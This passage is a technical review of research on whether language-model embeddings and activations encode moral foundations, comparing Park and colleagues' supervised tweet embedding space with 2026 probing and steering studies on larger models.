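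Park and colleagues tried every number of clusters (K) from 2 to 15. The silhouette of the supervised space peaks at K = 9, with a value of 0.15 and a cluster purity of 0.71. At K = 10, the number of moral elements, the values are 0.14 and 0.71. Park and colleagues point out that the peak is close to ten, but the difference between nine and ten clusters is tiny, and a silhouette of 0.15 is low. It means that a typical word is only about 15% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. They attribute the low values to the high number of dimensions. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that data with a poor silhouette can still give a well-separated plot, because methods such as UMAP use neighbourhoods rather than raw distances. The elements therefore probably overlap more than the plots suggest.

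The purity score is better evidence. About 70% of words fall in a cluster where their own element is the most common, compared with 56% for the starting model at K = 10. Training on whole tweets therefore improved the grouping of single words.

The similarity scores for words also help show whether shared topics explain the similarities between tweets. Betrayal and subversion words have a similarity of 51.0, almost the same as for the tweets, even though dictionary words aren't tied to a particular protest or election. They were also the closest pair of elements in the dictionary before training. This suggests that their meanings are related, since a traitor and a rebel both turn against something they were expected to support. The similarity of care and purity falls from 49.5 for tweets to 39.4 for words, so shared topics or phrases probably contributed to the higher score for tweets.

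Park and colleagues call the dictionary independent. Its words were collected independently, but it is based on MFT, and researchers who developed that theory helped create it, so the match does not confirm the theory's categories. Park and colleagues add that the dictionary rests on a sample from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It may lack words that people elsewhere associate with purity or authority, and the test would not show whether the space handles those words badly.

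The thesis includes a further test that the paper omits. Park used MoralStrength, a dictionary in which crowdworkers rated how strongly each word expresses a virtue or vice on a scale from 1 to 9. If the space captured strength, words with similar ratings would lie closer together, and the rank correlation between the difference in ratings and the similarity of the embeddings would be clearly negative. It was negative for all ten elements but very weak, from −0.05 to −0.13, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Park suggests that the network never learned degrees of strength because the labels showed which element a tweet was about but not how strongly the tweet expressed it.

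### Predicting the labels

Park and colleagues also test how well a linear probe can predict the labels from the embeddings. The probe is a single layer that computes a weighted sum of an embedding's 1,024 numbers for each of the eleven labels, including non-moral. The embeddings stay fixed while the probe trains. They divide the test set into five parts, train the probe on four and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored it on each part once.

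The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of true labels that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the eleven labels' F1 scores, so purity, with 72 test tweets, counts as much as non-moral, with 1,611. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all labels, which gives common labels more weight. Micro F1 is higher than macro F1 because non-moral makes up about 45% of the labels in the test set and is the easiest to predict.

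For comparison, Park and colleagues trained BERT end to end, so that the whole network adjusted to the classification task. They trained one version on the full training set and then on the test folds, and a second version only on the test folds.

| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised space with linear probe | 68.4 ± 3.1 | 56.7 ± 2.6 | 249 + 10 |
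| BERT, training set and test folds | 71.0 ± 1.5 | 62.2 ± 1.1 | 3,521 + 327 |
| BERT, test folds only | 66.2 ± 2.4 | 55.8 ± 1.2 | 0 + 313 |

The first number in the last column is the time on the training set, and the second is the time for the five rounds on the test set.

The fully trained BERT clearly leads in macro F1, and Park and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The comparison with the BERT trained only on the test folds is more informative. That version learned from about 2,600 tweets at a time, while the supervised space had already been trained on nearly 16,000, and their macro F1 scores differ by only 0.9 points. Park and colleagues' choice of settings may also have slightly inflated the probe's score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the space, since a linear probe cannot adjust the network beneath it. Still, somebody who only wants to classify tweets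 gains little from building the space first.

Park and colleagues cite the short training time as an advantage. Much of the gap with the fully trained BERT comes from the amount of data processed, since BERT was trained for ten passes over the whole training set and the space for two passes over its triples. The smaller BERT run took 313 seconds in total, compared with 259 for the space and its probe. The speed matters more if people reuse the space for several tasks.

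The scores vary widely between labels. Fairness reaches 71.4 and care 67.9, while purity gets 46.3, subversion 37.1 and degradation 32.2. Park and colleagues attribute the trouble with purity to its few examples, and its score does vary between rounds, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. But rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because degradation and subversion are both more common than purity and do worse. Tight clustering in the similarity table doesn't guarantee a high score either, since purity's training tweets cluster almost as tightly as those for care, yet the probe often fails to recognise new purity tweets.

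Most of the probe's errors concern whether a tweet is moral at all. Moral tweets that it classifies as non-moral or leaves without a label make up 50.5% of its errors, and non-moral tweets that it gives a moral label make up 30.6%. Confusion between foundations accounts for 17.3%, and confusion between the virtue and vice of one foundation for 1.6%. This fits the training, which left out most of the non-moral tweets. For the fully trained BERT, the shares are 28.5%, 36.9%, 30.7% and 3.9%, in the same order. Park and colleagues infer that BERT is worse at choosing the correct foundation, but that doesn't follow from shares of each model's own errors, because a model that recognises more of the moral tweets also has more opportunities to pick the wrong foundation.

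Wording can cause errors, as an example from Park's thesis shows. The probe predicted authority for a tweet labelled subversion, whose writer refuses to obey Putin. The tweet's nearest neighbour in the space was "trump is our leader we will obey", with a similarity of 0.914 out of 1, even though the two express opposite positions on obedience.

### New topics

Park and colleagues did not train the space on some topics and test it on others. The 2022 study by Liscio, Murukannaiah and three co-authors did this for an ordinary BERT classifier on the same tweets. Liscio and colleagues held out each of the seven topics in turn and compared several ways of training. These are the average scores on the held-out topic:

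| Training data | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The six other topics | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| The topic itself | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| The six others, then the topic itself | 74.2 | 54.2 |
| All seven topics together | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| None (always answer "non-moral") | 46.0 | 5.6 |

Leaving a topic out of training lowers both measures by eight to nine points compared with training on all seven. The classifier still does far better than one that always answers "non-moral", so part of what it learns carries over to the new topic. Results vary widely by topic. The classifier reached a micro F1 of 76.1 on Black Lives Matter tweets without having trained on any, perhaps because All Lives Matter was among its training topics, but only 49.2 on Hurricane Sandy. Training on one topic and testing on the other six gave even lower averages, 53.3 and 30.7 on the two measures.

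After training on the other six topics, a classifier that saw 10% of the new topic's tweets did about as well as one trained only on the new topic, with 90% of its tweets. But Liscio and colleagues also found that further training on a new topic made the classifier worse at the old ones. Its micro F1 on them fell from 73.4 to 66.2 when it trained on 90% of the new tweets. In about 60% of the errors on unseen topics, at least one human annotator had agreed with the prediction, so not all of these errors were serious.

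The same word can signal different moral elements in different debates. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each word pushed a classifier towards each moral element. "Treason" strongly influenced predictions of betrayal for Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6 standard deviations above the average word) but had much less influence for All Lives Matter tweets (2.6). The words that pointed to subversion also differed, with words such as "mayhem" doing so in All Lives Matter tweets and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter tweets. A single space for all topics may therefore place such words in positions that suit one debate but not another.

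In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when they transferred BERT models between the MFTC and a corpus of Reddit comments. Micro F1 fell by 14.9% when they trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, but by 1.5% in the other direction. A space trained only on tweets would probably face the harder of these two transfers.

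A high score on the MFTC doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere either. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) compares its detector CHARM, built on Llama 3.1, with an older one, Mformer. Mformer has the higher F1 on the MFTC, 0.77 against 0.72, with each virtue and vice merged into one foundation. CHARM does better on all five datasets that neither detector had trained on, which include debate arguments and rules of everyday conduct. CHARM uses a larger language model and more varied supervision, including passages that people marked as the reason for a label, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

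## Whether language models learn moral foundations without labels

Park and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary. They write that a pluralist approach to morality "cannot be simply learned through self-supervised learning", which means learning from text alone, for example by predicting missing words. Their experiments support a narrower claim about one kind of training. Studies from 2026 also found directions in larger language models that correspond to moral foundations, including in models trained only to predict the next word.

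### Three embedding spaces

Park and colleagues compare their supervised space with two others. The off-the-shelf space comes from a SimCSE model as Gao and colleagues published it. The unsupervised space comes from a SimCSE model trained further on the tweets without their labels.

| | Off-the-shelf | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster purity of dictionary words, K = 10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
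| Silhouette, K = 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Micro F1 of the linear probe | 59.4 | 58.0 | 68.4 |
| Macro F1 of the linear probe | 39.4 | 36.2 | 56.7 |

The supervised space scores best on every measure, and the UMAP plots of the other two show no visible clusters, but those two still contain a good deal of moral information. Cluster purity cannot be lower than the share of dictionary words that belong to the most common element. The off-the-shelf space scores 0.30 with two clusters, so that share is at most 30%. A score of 0.56 with ten clusters therefore means that words for the same element are already grouped together to a considerable degree.

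The probe reaches a macro F1 of 39.4 in the off-the-shelf space, far above the 5.6 that Liscio and colleagues got by always answering "non-moral". Even in the unsupervised space, it reaches an F1 of 56.7 for care and 50.3 for fairness, though only 16.3 for subversion and 14.3 for purity.

The probe learned from only about 2,600 tweets in each round, fewer than 60 of them about purity, whereas training the supervised space had already used far more labels. The supervised space could therefore lead because it is better arranged or because it had more labelled data. Training the probe on the full training set, with the off-the-shelf embeddings fixed, would help to separate these explanations, but Park and colleagues report no such test.

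Their similarity tables show the same faint structure. These are averages over the moral elements for the training tweets, rounded to whole numbers:

| Average similarity | Off-the-shelf | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with the same element | 25 | 25 | 65 |
| Two different virtues, or two different vices | 19 | 21 | 36 |
| A virtue and a vice | 13 | 20 | 17 |

The similarities follow the same order in all three embedding spaces. Tweets expressing the same moral element are most similar to one another before any training on tweets, and the virtues are already separate from the vices, but the margins are small. Harm tweets, for example, have a similarity of 22.0 to each other and 19.5 to betrayal tweets. According to the paper's main text, these tables show no meaningful similarities, while its appendix describes the off-the-shelf model as having "a limited level of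 knowledge". The appendix's description fits the numbers better, because the differences existed before supervised training, which greatly enlarged them.

### The matched comparison

The off-the-shelf model is a poor example of learning without labels because it is the supervised version of SimCSE, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, though the labels weren't about morality. The unsupervised space started from the unsupervised version of SimCSE, so its lower macro F1 (36.2, compared with 39.4 for the off-the-shelf model) doesn't show that training on unlabelled tweets did any harm.

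Park's thesis has the missing baseline, which the paper leaves out. These are the micro and macro F1 scores of each starting model before and after its training on tweets:

| Starting model | Training on tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SimCSE | With moral labels | 59.4 / 39.4 | 68.4 / 56.7 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE | Without labels | 58.4 / 37.1 | 58.0 / 36.2 |

The unsupervised model scores 0.4 and 0.9 points lower after training on unlabelled tweets, but its scores vary by about 3 points between rounds, so the training made no detectable difference. This is better evidence for the paper's claim than the paper's own comparison, because it compares the same starting model before and after training.

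This result is evidence about a narrow kind of self-supervision, since dropout-based training never pulls two different tweets together. Park and colleagues also measure uniformity, which is lower when the points are spread more evenly through the space. The unsupervised space scores −3.12 and the supervised space −2.27. Training that rewards an even spread is unlikely to produce clusters of any kind. The starting model had also been trained this way before, so the 29,147 tweets mostly continued the same training.

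### Directions in larger models

Large language models learn differently, by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which developers usually train further to follow instructions. Each layer of the model represents a text as lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can analyse much as they analyse embeddings.

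*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with about 340 million in BERT-large, the network Park and colleagues used for their sentence embeddings.

Yu and colleagues' method resembles the search for a moral direction by Schramowski and colleagues, except that it looks for a separate direction for each foundation. They took a published set of short scenarios and had a language model write more in the same style, which people then reviewed. This gave them over 200 scenarios per foundation, plus a control set about breaches of social convention. At each layer they averaged the activations for one foundation's scenarios (set A) and for a comparison set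 (B), and took the difference:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

They scaled v to length 1 and scored new texts by their position along it.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation tended to score higher than non-moral posts. They conclude that the structure emerges in pretraining and that later training only modifies it.

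The effects are modest. One of Yu and colleagues' measures is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one, where 0.5 is chance. The median across the base models is 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, and 0.61 for authority, the strongest. These figures are somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues used the Reddit labels to pick the layer with the clearest separation. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, non-moral posts tended to score higher than posts about the foundation at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, compared with 4% in the instruction-tuned version. However, moving from invented scenarios to real Reddit posts is a harder test than Park and colleagues' use of held-out tweets on the same seven topics.

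Yu and colleagues also found that the directions influence the models' output. They added a multiple of v to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. They chose the layer that responded best, so the effect may be weaker at other layers.

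Yu and colleagues go too far in seeing their findings as support for moral pluralism over the theory that all moral judgment concerns harm. They began with five sets of scenarios, so they were bound to get five directions, and two of these, loyalty and authority, nearly coincide in all 14 models. They also warn in their appendix against treating the results as a direct test of MFT.

### The relations between the directions

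*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines the angles between directions more closely. The study uses three base models from the OLMo family, with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters, and a version of MFT with liberty as a sixth foundation. A language model wrote 40 moral sentences for each foundation, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish the moral sentences from their neutral counterparts and used the probe's weights as that foundation's direction.

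The probes were almost perfect on the held-out sentences, but a probe that detected moral content in general, without separating care from fairness, would pass the same test. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions would be near 1 if all six had found the same general signal and near 0 if they had nothing in common. In the middle and late layers of the smallest model, it averaged about 0.26, or 75 degrees. Six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013 under the same procedure. The moral directions thus differ but share a component. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge rather than morality.

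The smallest model's developers released 37 versions from early in its pretraining, which also provide evidence about when the information appears. Before pretraining, the probes averaged 51% accuracy, which is chance level. They reached 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. So the model learned the distinction between moral and neutral sentences from text without moral labels, and the probes did not create it by themselves.

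The samples are small. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, or 64 examples, in a space of 2,048 dimensions or more. With so many dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 64 examples, so only its accuracy on held-out sentences is informative. Each foundation had 16 held-out sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

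A more serious doubt is that a direction seems to depend more on the choice of sentences than on the choice of foundation. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set of directions from 30 published scenarios and compared them with the first set in the largest model. The two directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average similarity of 0.41 under the same method. The study gives good evidence that pretraining separates moral from neutral text, but weaker evidence that it produces a stable direction for each foundation.

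MFT's founders expect the foundations to form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, but the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Yu and colleagues used far more scenarios and did not find the two groups either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care.

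In the smallest OLMo model, care and sanctity were the most frequent pairing, sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Care and purity were close in the supervised tweet space too, and care was also purity's nearest neighbour among the other elements in the off-the-shelf and unsupervised spaces. The religious language that Park and colleagues noticed in the tweets could not explain the OLMo result. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both foundations concern protecting something vulnerable. But Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from all other foundations in 12 of 14 models, so the pairing may depend on the sentences used.

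Loyalty and authority are more consistently close. They nearly coincide in Yu and colleagues' models. Reblitz-Richardson's main text gives every similarity for only one middle layer, where loyalty and authority are the two closest foundations. Their vices, betrayal and subversion, are also among the closest elements in Park and colleagues' embedding space.

### English and Chinese

Unlike the OLMo probes, a probe in *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has to distinguish all ten moral elements from each other. The researchers built pairs of sentences in English and Chinese that begin identically, with one ending in a virtue and the other in a vice. After "At the animal shelter", for example, one ending expresses compassion and the other apathy. On the activations of Llama 3.1, the probe chose the correct element 65.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 10% for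 random guessing.

The endings contain words from moral dictionaries, so the probe may partly detect vocabulary. Testing across languages helps to check this, because a Chinese sentence shares no words with an English one. Hu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each element in one language and tested it in the other. The probes for degradation transferred well in both directions, which suggests that they detect something more general than particular words. The probes for cheating, loyalty and subversion transferred poorly in both directions.

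Other elements transferred better in one direction. For care, accuracy was about 28 percentage points higher from Chinese to English than the reverse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the broad Confucian idea of benevolence, but differences between the two dictionaries could also explain it. Either way, some of what a probe detects in one language is specific to that language.

### Clusters and directions

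Park and colleagues looked mainly for clusters, whereas the 2026 studies looked mainly for directions. A space can contain one without the other. For example, suppose each tweet has two coordinates, the first for its topic (10 for the election, −10 for the hurricane) and the second for its moral element (1 for loyalty, −1 for fairness).

- Election tweet about loyalty: (10, 1)
- Hurricane tweet about loyalty: (−10, 1)
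- Election tweet about fairness: (10, −1)
- Hurricane tweet about fairness: (−10, −1)

The two loyalty tweets have a cosine similarity of (−100 + 1) / 101 = −0.98, so they look like opposites. The two election tweets have a similarity of (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98, although one is about loyalty and the other about fairness. K-means with two clusters would group the tweets by topic, and a plot would show no clusters by moral foundation. Yet a linear probe that uses only the second coordinate would classify all four correctly.

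Dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 moves the loyalty tweets to (1, 10) and (−1, 10), where their similarity is 0.98. The election tweets move to (1, 10) and (1, −10), where their similarity is −0.98. The space now has clear moral clusters, although the rescaling added no information about any tweet. It only required knowing which coordinate to stretch, and labels provide that knowledge.

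Supervised contrastive training may do something similar on a larger scale. That would explain why the order of similarities in Park and colleagues' tables stays the same while the gaps widen. The training could also have added distinctions that the starting model lacked. The higher F1 scores don't distinguish between these possibilities, because stretching an existing direction would also make it easier for a probe to find with only 2,600 examples.

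Reblitz-Richardson clustered the largest OLMo model's activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels, and the clusters barely matched the foundations. At the best layer, agreement was 0.032 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The silhouette scores of 0.06 to 0.08 were about as low as the 0.06 for Park and colleagues' off-the-shelf embedding space. Linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations for each foundation, were almost perfect on the same model, though they had the easier task of distinguishing each foundation from neutral text.

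The newer studies also used labels to find the directions, so they don't show that a language model sorts text by moral foundation unprompted. The base models did acquire information without labels, and researchers can use a labelled sample to recover moral distinctions from it.

### What remains confounded

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. The 2026 models are about 4 to 200 times the size of BERT-large and learned from much more text. They learned to predict the next word, whereas BERT learned to fill in missing words, and SimCSE's contrastive training then changed BERT's embeddings.

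The studies also used different texts. The tweets are short and often have several labels, and their annotators disagreed a lot. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, confident label, and Reblitz-Richardson and Hu and colleagues used sentences written to illustrate one element each. A model could score higher on these posts and sentences than on the tweets without representing morality any better.

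The type of test probably explains much of the apparent conflict, because different tests of the same model give different results. The off-the-shelf space shows no moral clusters in a plot but gives a macro F1 of 39.4, and the largest OLMo model shows a similar contrast. Neither case shows whether a larger model would organise the tweets better than BERT does. Researchers could test this by running Park and colleagues' cluster, similarity and probe tests on the activations of a base Llama model, using the same tweets and the same number of labels for every probe.
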